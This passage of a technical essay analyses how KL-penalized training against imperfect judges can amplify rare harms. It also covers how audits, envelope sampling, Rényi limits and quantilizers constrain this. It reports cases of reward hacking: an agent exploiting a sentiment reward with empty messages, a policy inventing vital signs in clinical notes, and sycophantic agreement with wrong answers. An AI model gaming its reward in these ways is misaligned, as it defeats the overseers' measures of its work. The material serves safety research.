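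Moya and colleagues also stress that the penalty limits the size of a change and not its direction. Its formula contains the two policies' probabilities and nothing about which responses are correct. Likewise, raising a disastrous action from one in a million to 1.2% takes the same 0.1 nats as raising a harmless one, such as writing the log in Latin. (The penalty doesn't stand in the way of safety either. Dropping a one-in-a-million action altogether takes about a millionth of a nat.)

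All of these figures are worst cases that the KL penalty allows, but maximizing the score alone would rarely lead to them. Suppose scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the one-in-a-million action scores half a point above average. Using 0.1 nats of KL divergence to make that action more likely raises the average score by 0.006 points. The most that 0.1 nats can raise the average is 0.45 points, and the policy that does so takes the harmful action only 13% more often than the base policy did. Whether training comes near the worst case therefore depends on the missed harm's reward advantage relative to $\beta$.

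### An imitator's leftover probabilities

If the base probability $q$ were zero for the worst actions, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy could take them. One might hope for this because a base policy learns largely by imitating people, and no competent engineer would delete a customer's production database to save time.

But an imitator can't learn from finitely many examples that something never happens. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to every rate of skipping backups from 0 to 100%, and then learns from $n$ database moves, all with a backup. Its probability that the next move will skip the backup is $1/(n+2)$. After a million moves with backups, that probability is still about one in a million, and a KL budget of 0.1 nats is enough to raise it to 1.2%. With a thousand times more data, skipping every backup would require only 6.9 more nats.

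Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) turn this worry into a theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They distinguish the trusted people, the base policy that imitates them, and the trained policy that the penalty keeps close to the base policy. Staying close to the base policy is useful only if it means the trained policy also acts much as the people would.

A policy can stay close to an imitator that is itself close to the engineer and still be far from the engineer, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. That inequality is why two towns that each lie within a mile of a third must lie within two miles of each other. Suppose the engineer never deletes the database, while the imitator and the trained policy both delete it 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the trained policy from the imitator is 0, and that of the engineer from the imitator is 0.005 nats,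 but the divergence of the trained policy from the engineer is infinite. Learning to predict the engineer's actions makes only the engineer's divergence from the imitator small, and that divergence barely changes when the imitator gives a little probability to something the engineer would never do.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator known as Solomonoff induction. Its predictions are a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's behaviour. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs then lose weight if they predict the observed actions badly.

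Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. For every program that fits the past, a slightly longer one behaves identically until $E$ and then pursues reward as well as it can. The extra code describes $E$, the reward and a target for the search, and includes some fixed machinery to connect them. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Past data cannot separate the two programs because they have made the same predictions. When $E$ occurs, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict the demonstrator will now pursue reward single-mindedly.

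A policy that really does so is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats from the imitator, for the same reason that a budget of $K$ nats permits anything with a base probability above $e^{-K}$. (The paper divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit but doesn't affect the argument.) If the extra code took 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats would allow near-optimal reward-seeking for the rest of the agent's life. That averages less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens.

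The limit doesn't depend on what the demonstrators did or on how many of their actions the imitator learned from. More data uses up the simple first-time events, so the next one takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events as plain as the clock reaching a certain time, since some very large numbers have very short descriptions. An agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its budget, as long as it copies the imitator in the meantime.

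The reward in this theorem lies between 0 and 1, so clipping the scores doesn't help here, although it prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. To get from high reward to harm, Cohen and colleagues must also assume that near-maximal reward is attainable only by unsafe means, such as seizing control of the reward signal. They cite other work to support this assumption, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

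A weaker premise may be enough for missed harms. The construction works for any behaviour with a short description, whether or not it maximizes reward, and "from now on, skip every backup" is short. So an ideal imitator would still give appreciable probability to a policy of never making backups at, for example, the first move to a new kind of server. On familiar servers, the record of careful moves lowers that probability, as in the $1/(n+2)$ calculation.

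### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral writes the student's side of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the trained agent writes the teacher's side. The base policy is also Mixtral. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rates how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the rating as its reward. Each conversation ends after 256 tokens.

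They first tried the usual penalty with a fixed weight per token but could not make it work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a weight large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the network, so that its total KL divergence can't exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token.

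With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply is usually empty too, and the classifier rates it as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges leave room for more of them, so the total reward is high even though each reply earns only an ordinary score. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages only some of the time.

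In both cases the agent used most of its KL budget on the first few messages. After several empty messages in a row, Mixtral itself predicts another empty one, so sending one adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

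GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the policy with the smaller budget, where the base model counts as a budget of zero:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats over 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A policy that is 10 nats from its base can do every time something that its base does once in 22,026 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, as the agent did. They infer that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure the agent's distance from those people.

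The experiment comprises only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent had not learned to earn much reward. The remaining 10-nat runs therefore show what a successful optimizer does with that budget, but not how often training produces one. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the step in their argument that near-optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. The experiment also produced no harm worse than the student feeling ignored.

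### KL against total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues argue that KL divergence is still a better choice than total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it went. They prove that if a limit on total variation is the only restraint, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. This is true even if the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation. Moving 1% of the probability takes the same amount of total variation whether it goes to a common action or to one the base policy would never take, so the optimizer moves all of it to the action with the highest expected reward. Under a KL limit, an action that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

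In practice the difference is smaller than that contrast suggests. The function that computes a language model's token probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every text is possible unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. If an action has a base probability of one in a billion, a total variation limit of 1% allows it 1% of the time, and a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows it 0.68% of the time. The KL limit is much stricter only for actions that are far rarer, like the gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found.

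The theorem about imitators also does not directly apply to real systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network trained on text is not an explicit Bayesian reasoner. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists within a certain divergence, but not that training would find it, and nobody knows how many bits the extra code would take for a real reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises there should make us wary of systems that come closer to it. That seems a good reason not to expect better imitation to solve the problem by itself. They propose a different kind of imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they have no practical way to build it yet.

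## Measuring what a judge misses

A KL penalty doesn't limit how bad a missed harm can be, so a developer needs some other way to find out. That means measuring a tail, and three different tails are relevant:

| Tail | What a developer has to observe |
|---|---|
| Scores, $U$ | The judge's output |
| Judge errors, $X$ | The score and the real consequences of the same actions |
| Real harm, $H$, among actions the judge passes | The real consequences of actions the judge did not flag |

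Training logs record every score, so examining the tail of $U$ requires no extra measurements. But that tail doesn't show harms that the judge leaves out of its forecasts.

Comparing scores with real outcomes gives the tail of $X$ but mixes two kinds of error. In the database example, the false report and the skipped backup both have an error of 500 hours. A heavy tail in $X$ could therefore consist entirely of worthless actions that the judge overrates.

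The tail of harm among passed actions depends on how often severe harms occur and how often the judge misses them. If harms over all actions have tail index $\alpha$, and the judge's miss rate falls with severity $h$ like $h^{-\gamma}$, then harms among passed actions have tail index $\alpha + \gamma$, because the density of harm is multiplied by the miss rate. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7, the upper end of the range for cyber losses. If the judge misses disasters as often as small mishaps, the index stays at 0.7 and the average missed harm is infinite. If the miss rate falls tenfold whenever the harm gets a hundred times worse, the index rises to 1.2 and the average is finite. The tests of judges described earlier don't measure how the miss rate changes with severity, so we can't use them to determine which case is closer to the truth.

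### Score tails in two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores, which is the easiest tail to measure. They examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard test. One was a small model with 1.4 billion parameters, based on Pythia, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens and scored these with Starling.

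They examined the scores with quantile–quantile (Q-Q) plots, which show each observed value, in sorted order, against the value expected at that rank from a reference distribution. The points lie on a straight line if the reference fits, and the highest points rise above that line if the data have a heavier upper tail than the reference. An exponential reference is useful here because the exponential distribution marks the border between light and heavy tails.

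They also used the Hill estimator, which measures the index of a power-law tail. It takes the $k$ largest values and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{1}{\hat\xi}.$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the largest value, $x_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. The estimator works because, when a power-law variable exceeds a threshold, the logarithm of its ratio to that threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. If the five largest losses in a record are 10,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 hours, then $k$ is 4, the average logarithm is 1.2 and the estimated tail index is 0.84. With so few losses, the standard error is about half the estimate. People usually calculate $\hat\xi$ for many values of $k$ and look for a range where it stays level. Under a light tail,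 the estimate keeps drifting toward zero as the threshold rises.

The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. In the second case, the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never levelled off, both signs of a light tail.

It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Taken at face value, 0.20 means a power law with a tail index of 5. But the top 200 of 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution would give an estimate of about 0.17, so a value near 0.2 is consistent with either a light tail or a moderately heavy one. Adding a constant to every score also changes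 the estimate, and a reward model learned from comparisons between texts has no natural zero, unlike harm measured in hours. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the scores for Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a generator of random tokens.

Another check measures how fast the largest score grows with the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues work with tails that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$, for which the expected maximum of $n$ samples grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, so the expected maximum grows by a factor of about 1.4 for a normal tail ($\theta = 2$), 2 for an exponential tail and 4 for a heavy tail with $\theta = 1/2$. For a power law with index 2, it grows tenfold. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for the claim that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, but the measurements by Kwa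 and colleagues mostly suggest that they are not.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens in a sequence to raise its score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Using this sequence 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A policy with the same divergence could raise the score far more by producing only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's texts.

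This is decent evidence that these two models did not have the kind of tail that Theorem 1 relies on. It isn't proof, because the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. It also doesn't carry over to consequence judges, because both models rate text, whereas a judge that forecasts hours or dollars uses a scale with no natural ceiling. Repeating the tests on such a judge may not take much computing time, since the originals took about 13 hours of GPU time.

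Such tests are good at finding overrated actions. In a training experiment, Kwa and colleagues used a reward model as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. The policy still filled its texts with "the", and its score passed a billion, which anyone watching the scores would have noticed. By contrast, a policy that learned to skip backups would raise its average score by at most half a point, which would be harder to notice.

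### Ten thousand clean audits

Measuring the harms a judge misses requires checking what the actions it approved actually do. Suppose an auditor checks $n$ of these actions, chosen at random, and finds no catastrophes. If catastrophes occur at a rate $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the audit rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

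Even if 10,000 audits find no catastrophes, the catastrophe rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If each catastrophe does a million hours of damage, the expected loss at that rate is 300 hours per action, while a successful database move is worth only 10 hours.

| Harm of one catastrophe (hours) | Expected loss per action that 10,000 clean audits permit (hours) | Clean audits needed to limit it to 1 hour |
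|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 300 | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The number of clean audits needed to limit the expected loss grows in proportion to the harm a missed action could cause. If nothing else limits that harm, no number of clean audits is enough.

The result also applies only to the policy that produced the audited actions. Suppose the 10,000 actions came from the base policy, which commits the catastrophe at the highest rate the result allows, 3 in 10,000. A trained policy only 0.1 nats away could commit it 2.8% of the time, for an expected loss of 28,000 hours per action. This is a worst case, and training would come near it only if the catastrophic action had a large enough reward advantage. Still, a developer who audits before training should audit again afterwards.

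Auditing outcomes also takes more checks than auditing risks. If there is a 90% chance that ten database moves without a backup will all succeed, an auditor who records only what happened will usually find nothing wrong. An auditor who assesses what *could* have happened can see the danger from a single move, but has to predict consequences, as the judge does, and may miss the same harms.

Audits can set a much tighter limit when they target the actions that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose only 1% of an agent's actions touch live data, and no other action can cause a catastrophe. If all 10,000 audits go to that 1%, a clean result limits the rate to 3 in 10,000 of those actions, or 3 in a million overall. The permitted loss in the example falls from 300 hours to 3. This limit holds only if the auditor is right that the other 99% are harmless.

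### Extrapolating from milder harms

Catastrophes may be too rare to count, but milder harms might be common enough to show how quickly the rate falls with severity. If harms above a threshold $u$ follow a power law, then

$$\Pr(H > h) = \Pr(H > u)\left(\frac{h}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 10,000 audits find 40 actions that the judge passed but that each did more than 100 hours of damage, and the Hill estimator gives a tail index of 1.5. The standard error is roughly $1.5/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.24, so indices from 1.03 to 1.97 lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

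| Tail index | Chance of more than 1 million hours of harm | Expected loss per action from harms above 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 1 in 19 billion | 0.8 hours |
| 1.5 | 1 in 250 million | 1.2 hours |
| 1.03 | 1 in 3.3 million | 14 hours |

This is much more informative than a count of zero catastrophes. Even the pessimistic row allows an expected loss of only 14 hours, compared with 300 in the previous calculation. But the estimated chance of a catastrophe varies by a factor of more than 5,000 across the table, and the expected loss would be infinite if the index were only slightly below 1.03.

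These figures also assume that one power law describes both mild and severe harms, which fails if catastrophes happen in a different way. Suppose a firm's agent sometimes deletes files, and staff restore them from a backup within a few hours. The record shows many small losses with a light tail. Then the agent deletes a storage volume that also holds the backups, as happened at PocketOS. The earlier losses were small only because the backups survived, so the record doesn't show how much harm a deletion does without them. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime.

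The judge can introduce a similar break. If it recognizes most commands that do moderate damage but misses an unusual one that does enormous damage, its miss rate rises with severity, and extrapolating from the moderate cases underestimates the risk. Training can also make one harmful action more common without affecting the milder harms used to make the forecast. The method also requires knowing how much harm the mild cases actually do, which can't be determined from the scores.

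### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, avoid audits by studying the training run more closely. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The training record may contain every prompt, response and verdict, along with the network's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step, but it contains no other information about which responses are correct.

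Proposition 4.1 concerns detection. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but every accepted response is correct in one, while some are wrong in the other. We run the same training procedure in both, with the same random choices. The policies start out identical, so they produce the same first response, get the same verdict from the checker, and receive the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two training records are identical. Any alarm based on the record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither. Averaged over the random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

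Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. However the accepted responses divide into correct and wrong, swapping the two labels would leave the record unchanged. A method that guesses a response's label from the record therefore makes the same guess in both cases. Its error rates in the two cases add up to one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

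No penalty or other adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce errors without identifying them (Proposition 4.3). If such an adjustment makes accepted errors less common in one world, it makes correct responses less common in the opposite world.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation with a penalty that discourages policies whose reward changes steeply with the weights. They tried four strengths, including zero, under one labelling and its reverse, and measured how often the policy was reducing errors without losing correct responses. No strength achieved this under both labellings. Under the first, only the strongest penalty did, at fewer than a quarter of the recorded times. With the labels swapped, it happened all the time with no penalty, more than half the time with the weakest penalty and never with the two stronger ones.

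The propositions concern accept-or-reject checkers, but the argument for Proposition 4.1 applies equally to graded scores, because training uses $U$ and never $V$. For example, a log of a thousand database moves without a backup, each with a score of 10.5, would be the same whether skipping the backup has an expected loss of 500 hours or none.

Reading logs can still be useful despite these results. A person who reads that log and knows what happens to databases without backups has information that the record doesn't contain. Moya and colleagues note that such knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds, and the impossibility proof no longer applies if it rules out the ones the proof relies on. A monitor that looks for suspicious commands can therefore work, but only as well as the prior knowledge built into it about which commands are dangerous. Real losses after deployment also provide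 outside information, but only once the harm has happened.

### Correcting the policy with audits

If the record isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to add true labels for some accepted responses. Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, a method for using these labels.

A simple method would change the network's weights in the direction that makes the audited errors less likely. But correct responses depend on the same weights, so this can make them less likely as well. The correction therefore removes the part of the change that would affect how often the checker accepts a response. Let $g$ be the direction that increases acceptance fastest, and let $p_e$ be the probability of an accepted error. The weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

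$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_e,$$

where $P_\perp$ removes any component along $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is perpendicular to $g$, it leaves the growth of total acceptance unchanged at that moment. Accepted responses are either errors or correct, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses.

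The correction must still outweigh training's push toward errors. Let $q$ be the share of errors among accepted responses, $D$ an upper limit on that push, and $\kappa$ a measure of how effectively the correction can separate errors from correct responses. If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy can make, Theorem 5.1 limits the share at time $t$ to

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \big(q(0) - q_\infty\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}.$$

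The limit moves exponentially from the initial share of errors toward $q_\infty$, which is smaller when the correction is stronger.

In a simulation with full audits, the simple method at first made both errors and correct responses less common, while the projected version reduced errors and increased correct responses throughout. The same correction produced the results reported earlier for the digit-replacement task, where auditing a quarter of the accepted answers removed nearly all the errors. In that test, Moya and colleagues trained for 20 rounds with each of five random seeds.

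Partial audits can work because errors of the same kind push the weights in similar directions, so correcting some of them suppresses the others. To estimate the full effect, the method divides each audited error's contribution by its chance of being audited, so an error found at a 25% audit rate counts four times.

However, errors were common in this test from the start, making up 30% of the demonstrations. With 256 responses per training step and a quarter of them audited, an action that occurs once in a thousand responses would turn up in an audit about once every 16 steps, and a one-in-a-million action about once every 15,600. Until an action turns up in an audit, the correction acts against it only if it shares features with errors the auditor has already found. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit rates make individual corrections noisy, and that their guarantee doesn't cover accepted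 responses that have no chance of being audited.

### Choosing which actions to label

Random audits of typical behaviour waste most of their labels on actions the judge already scores correctly. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs an expert should label so that the corrected judge is safe to train against. They collect a small number of true labels, use them to correct the judge, and then train the policy.

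Let $\rho$ be the distribution from which they draw the outputs to label, and $r$ the repaired score. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one, trained on $V$ itself, by at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C(\rho)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(V - r).$$

(The comparison includes the same KL penalty for both policies. The paper's $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ here.) The variance measures how much error remains on the kind of outputs the expert labelled. The *coverage factor* $C(\rho)$ measures how much more likely an output could become after training than it was when the expert drew the sample. If training makes some unlabelled output a thousand times more common, even a tiny average error on the labelled sample does not rule out a large average error after training.

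Samples from the base policy can have a very large coverage factor. In the three-action example, the base policy commits the missed harm 0.1% of the time, and the policy trained at $\beta = 0.05$ commits it 96% of the time, so the factor is at least 960. An expert who labeled 100 samples from the base policy would have a 90% chance of never seeing the harm.

An alternative is to train against the unrepaired judge first and label the optimized policy's outputs, but this can miss errors other than the judge's largest. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that gave four bad outputs bonuses of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimized policy nearly always chose the first, so labels from it repaired that error and left the other three, one of which a policy trained on the repaired judge could then exploit. The labels can also miss a harm that has only a small advantage, because the optimized policy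 may rarely commit it. In our example, labeling would expose the missed harm immediately at $\beta = 0.05$, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimized policy commits it only 0.27% of the time.

*Envelope sampling* starts from the optimized policy and gives extra weight to outputs that are rare under it. To calculate the weights, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every possible true utility that differs from the judge's score by a limited amount. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any of these utilities could give it. These maxima form the envelope, which they rescale to get the sampling distribution. No distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor.

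If $s$ is an output's probability under the optimized policy, its unscaled weight in the envelope is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = \min\!\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}.$$

$S$ limits how much the judge's error can vary from one output to another, and $M$ limits its standard deviation under the optimized policy. In the three-action example at $\beta = 0.5$, with $M = 1.5$ and $S = 3$, the share of labels that go to the missed harm depends on the source of the sample:

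| Source of the actions to label | Share that are the missed harm |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% |
| Optimized policy | 0.27% |
| Envelope | 34% |

In practice, the researchers draw outputs from the optimized policy and randomly discard some of them, keeping rare outputs more often than common ones.

The test used trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The judge was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The model could give only the right answer or the user's answer, so the optimized policy could be calculated exactly without training. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the unrepaired judge raised this to 37.7%. After the judge was repaired with 256 labels, the error rate was 33.5% if the labels came from the base policy, 4.8% from the optimized policy and 2.1% from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about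 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the optimized policy and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

In a more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded documented vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes, then trained the policy against the revised judge. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the figure was 19.8% if the eight notes came from the base policy and 1.0% if they came from the envelope.

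The clinical results don't show that sampling from the envelope is better than sampling from the optimized policy. In a comparison after shorter training, severe fabrications appeared in 1 of 192 notes with labels from the optimized policy, 4 with labels from the envelope, and 29 with labels from the base policy. Sampling from the optimized policy clearly failed only in the simulation with four different bonuses.

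The formula suggests one reason for the similarity. Any exact wording of a long text is extremely unlikely, so with a moderate $S$ the rare-output bonus is almost the same for every text, and the envelope is nearly the same as the optimized policy. In the clinical test, the researchers aimed to keep 80% of the draws, and the two methods chose 17 of the same 24 notes.

The assumption that the judge's error is limited also fits missed harms badly. The error for skipping the backup is 500 hours, far above an $S$ of 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In our example, the envelope would still find the action, and a truthful label would then reveal the full harm. Raising $S$ to 500 would restore the guarantee, but for a language model it would spread the labels almost evenly over an enormous range of texts, most of which no policy is likely to produce.

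Audit correction and envelope sampling both need a source of truth. In the digit task and the trivia test, the researchers knew the right answers. In the clinical test, another language model stood in for physicians, so the experiment can't detect errors that this model shares with the judge.

It is much harder to find out whether an action is harmful when the harm is delayed or irreversible. An auditor could run a database move on a disposable copy, but if the move fails once in a hundred runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and all those runs produce one label. If the harm appears only months later, when someone needs a record that the move silently dropped, the label arrives after training has ended. Some harms can't be tested with a trial run at all. The auditor can instead check for a precaution, and it takes only a moment to see whether a backup exists.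 But that check finds only the harms that backups prevent, and the auditor has to know in advance that backups matter.

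## Limits on optimization that still hold under heavy tails

Audits can only find a missed harm if the auditor recognizes it. A developer can instead limit how much more common training makes *any* action, including actions whose harm nobody has noticed. A KL penalty doesn't do this well because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make a rare action thousands of times more common while adding only a fraction of a nat to the KL divergence. Stricter limits differ in how heavy-tailed the harm can be before they fail.

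### Rényi divergence and the moments of harm

Let $w(a) = \pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ be the density ratio of an action. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[w^\alpha\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the order of the divergence, not the tail index. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the variance of $w$ under the base policy. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios.

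The expected harm of the trained policy is the average of $wH$ under the base policy. Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wH] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[w^\alpha\right]^{1/\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[H^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

The first factor is $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha\big)$ by the definition of $D_\alpha$. So a limit on $D_\alpha$ also limits expected harm, provided the average of $H^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ under the base policy (the moment of $H$ of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$) is finite.

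At order 2, harm must have a finite second moment, and so a finite variance. For a cap on the density ratio itself, a finite mean is enough. As the order falls toward 1, higher and higher moments must be finite, and KL needs the average of $e^{\lambda H}$ to be finite for some $\lambda > 0$. If harm is lognormal, every moment is finite but that exponential average isn't, so there is a limit at every order above 1 but not for KL.

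The table applies these limits to an action with a base probability of one in a million and a harm of a million hours, so its expected harm under the base policy is 1 hour. In each row, the divergence of that row's order is at most 0.193 nats.

| Order | Harm must have a finite | Tail index of power laws covered | Highest expected harm (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | exponential moment | none | 21,500 |
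| 2 | variance | above 2 | 463 |
| 3 | moment of order 1.5 | above 1.5 | 78 |
| 10 | moment of order 1.11 | above 1.11 | 4.6 |
| ∞ (density cap) | mean | above 1 | 1.2 |

The rows allow different amounts of movement from the base policy, because $D_\alpha$ never decreases as the order rises, so the same number of nats is a tighter limit at a higher order. Comparing policies at equal KL is fairer. Keeping the better of two draws from the base policy uses at most 0.193 nats of KL and at most doubles expected harm, to 2 hours. The worst policy with the same KL divergence reaches 21,500 hours.

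If harm lacks the required moment, a Rényi limit fails in the same way as a KL limit, but more slowly. Suppose harm has a tail index of 1.5, so that a harm of $10^6$ hours has a probability of about $10^{-9}$ and a harm of $10^{12}$ hours about $10^{-18}$. Under a Rényi limit of 0.1 nats at order 2, a policy can make the first harm likely enough to contribute 10 hours of expected harm, and the second likely enough to contribute 324. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the figures are 6,800 and about 2.9 billion hours.

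If average harm across actions had a tail index below 1, as many loss records do, the base policy's expected harm would be infinite, so a multiple of it would set no limit. A density cap would still limit the chance of large harms. If no action becomes more than ten times as common, the chance of exceeding any given level of harm rises at most tenfold, whatever the tail. Under a power law with index 0.7, the level of harm that the policy exceeds one time in a thousand then grows by at most a factor of about 27.

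### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy that obeys a density cap by construction. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces, ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so those actions become ten times as common and all others disappear. No density ratio exceeds $1/q$, and therefore

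$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[H] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[H].$$

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected it.

No policy with the same cap achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same with the next highest, until the probability runs out.

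The cap works well against rare harms but poorly against common ones. Under a 0.1-quantilizer, a one-in-a-million disaster has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of happening. In the database example, the base policy already skips the backup 5% of the time, and skipping has the highest score. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore skips it half the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer always skips it. The guarantee holds in both cases, but expected harm rises from 25 hours per move under the base policy to a disastrous 250 or 500 hours.

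The developer may also not know the base policy's expected harm, only that the judge's scores are about right on average for the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when that is enough. Suppose the average judge error $X$ under the base policy is at most $k$, and the judge never underrates an action by more than $c$. A quantilizer's average true utility is then at least

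$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

The last term is there because the average error can be small even when the judge scores some actions far too high, as long as it scores others far too low. A quantilizer picks mainly from the overrated actions.

If the judge can underrate without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all, and only exact imitation of the base policy does. If instead the judge can never *overrate* by more than some amount, quantilizing gives a worse guarantee than either imitation or simply taking the highest-scoring action. So the best case for a quantilizer is a judge that misses severe harms but rarely raises wild false alarms. A judge that often forecasts disasters that never happen breaks the assumption. (The earlier limit on harm does not have this problem, because it starts from the base policy's expected harm, which false alarms cannot offset.)

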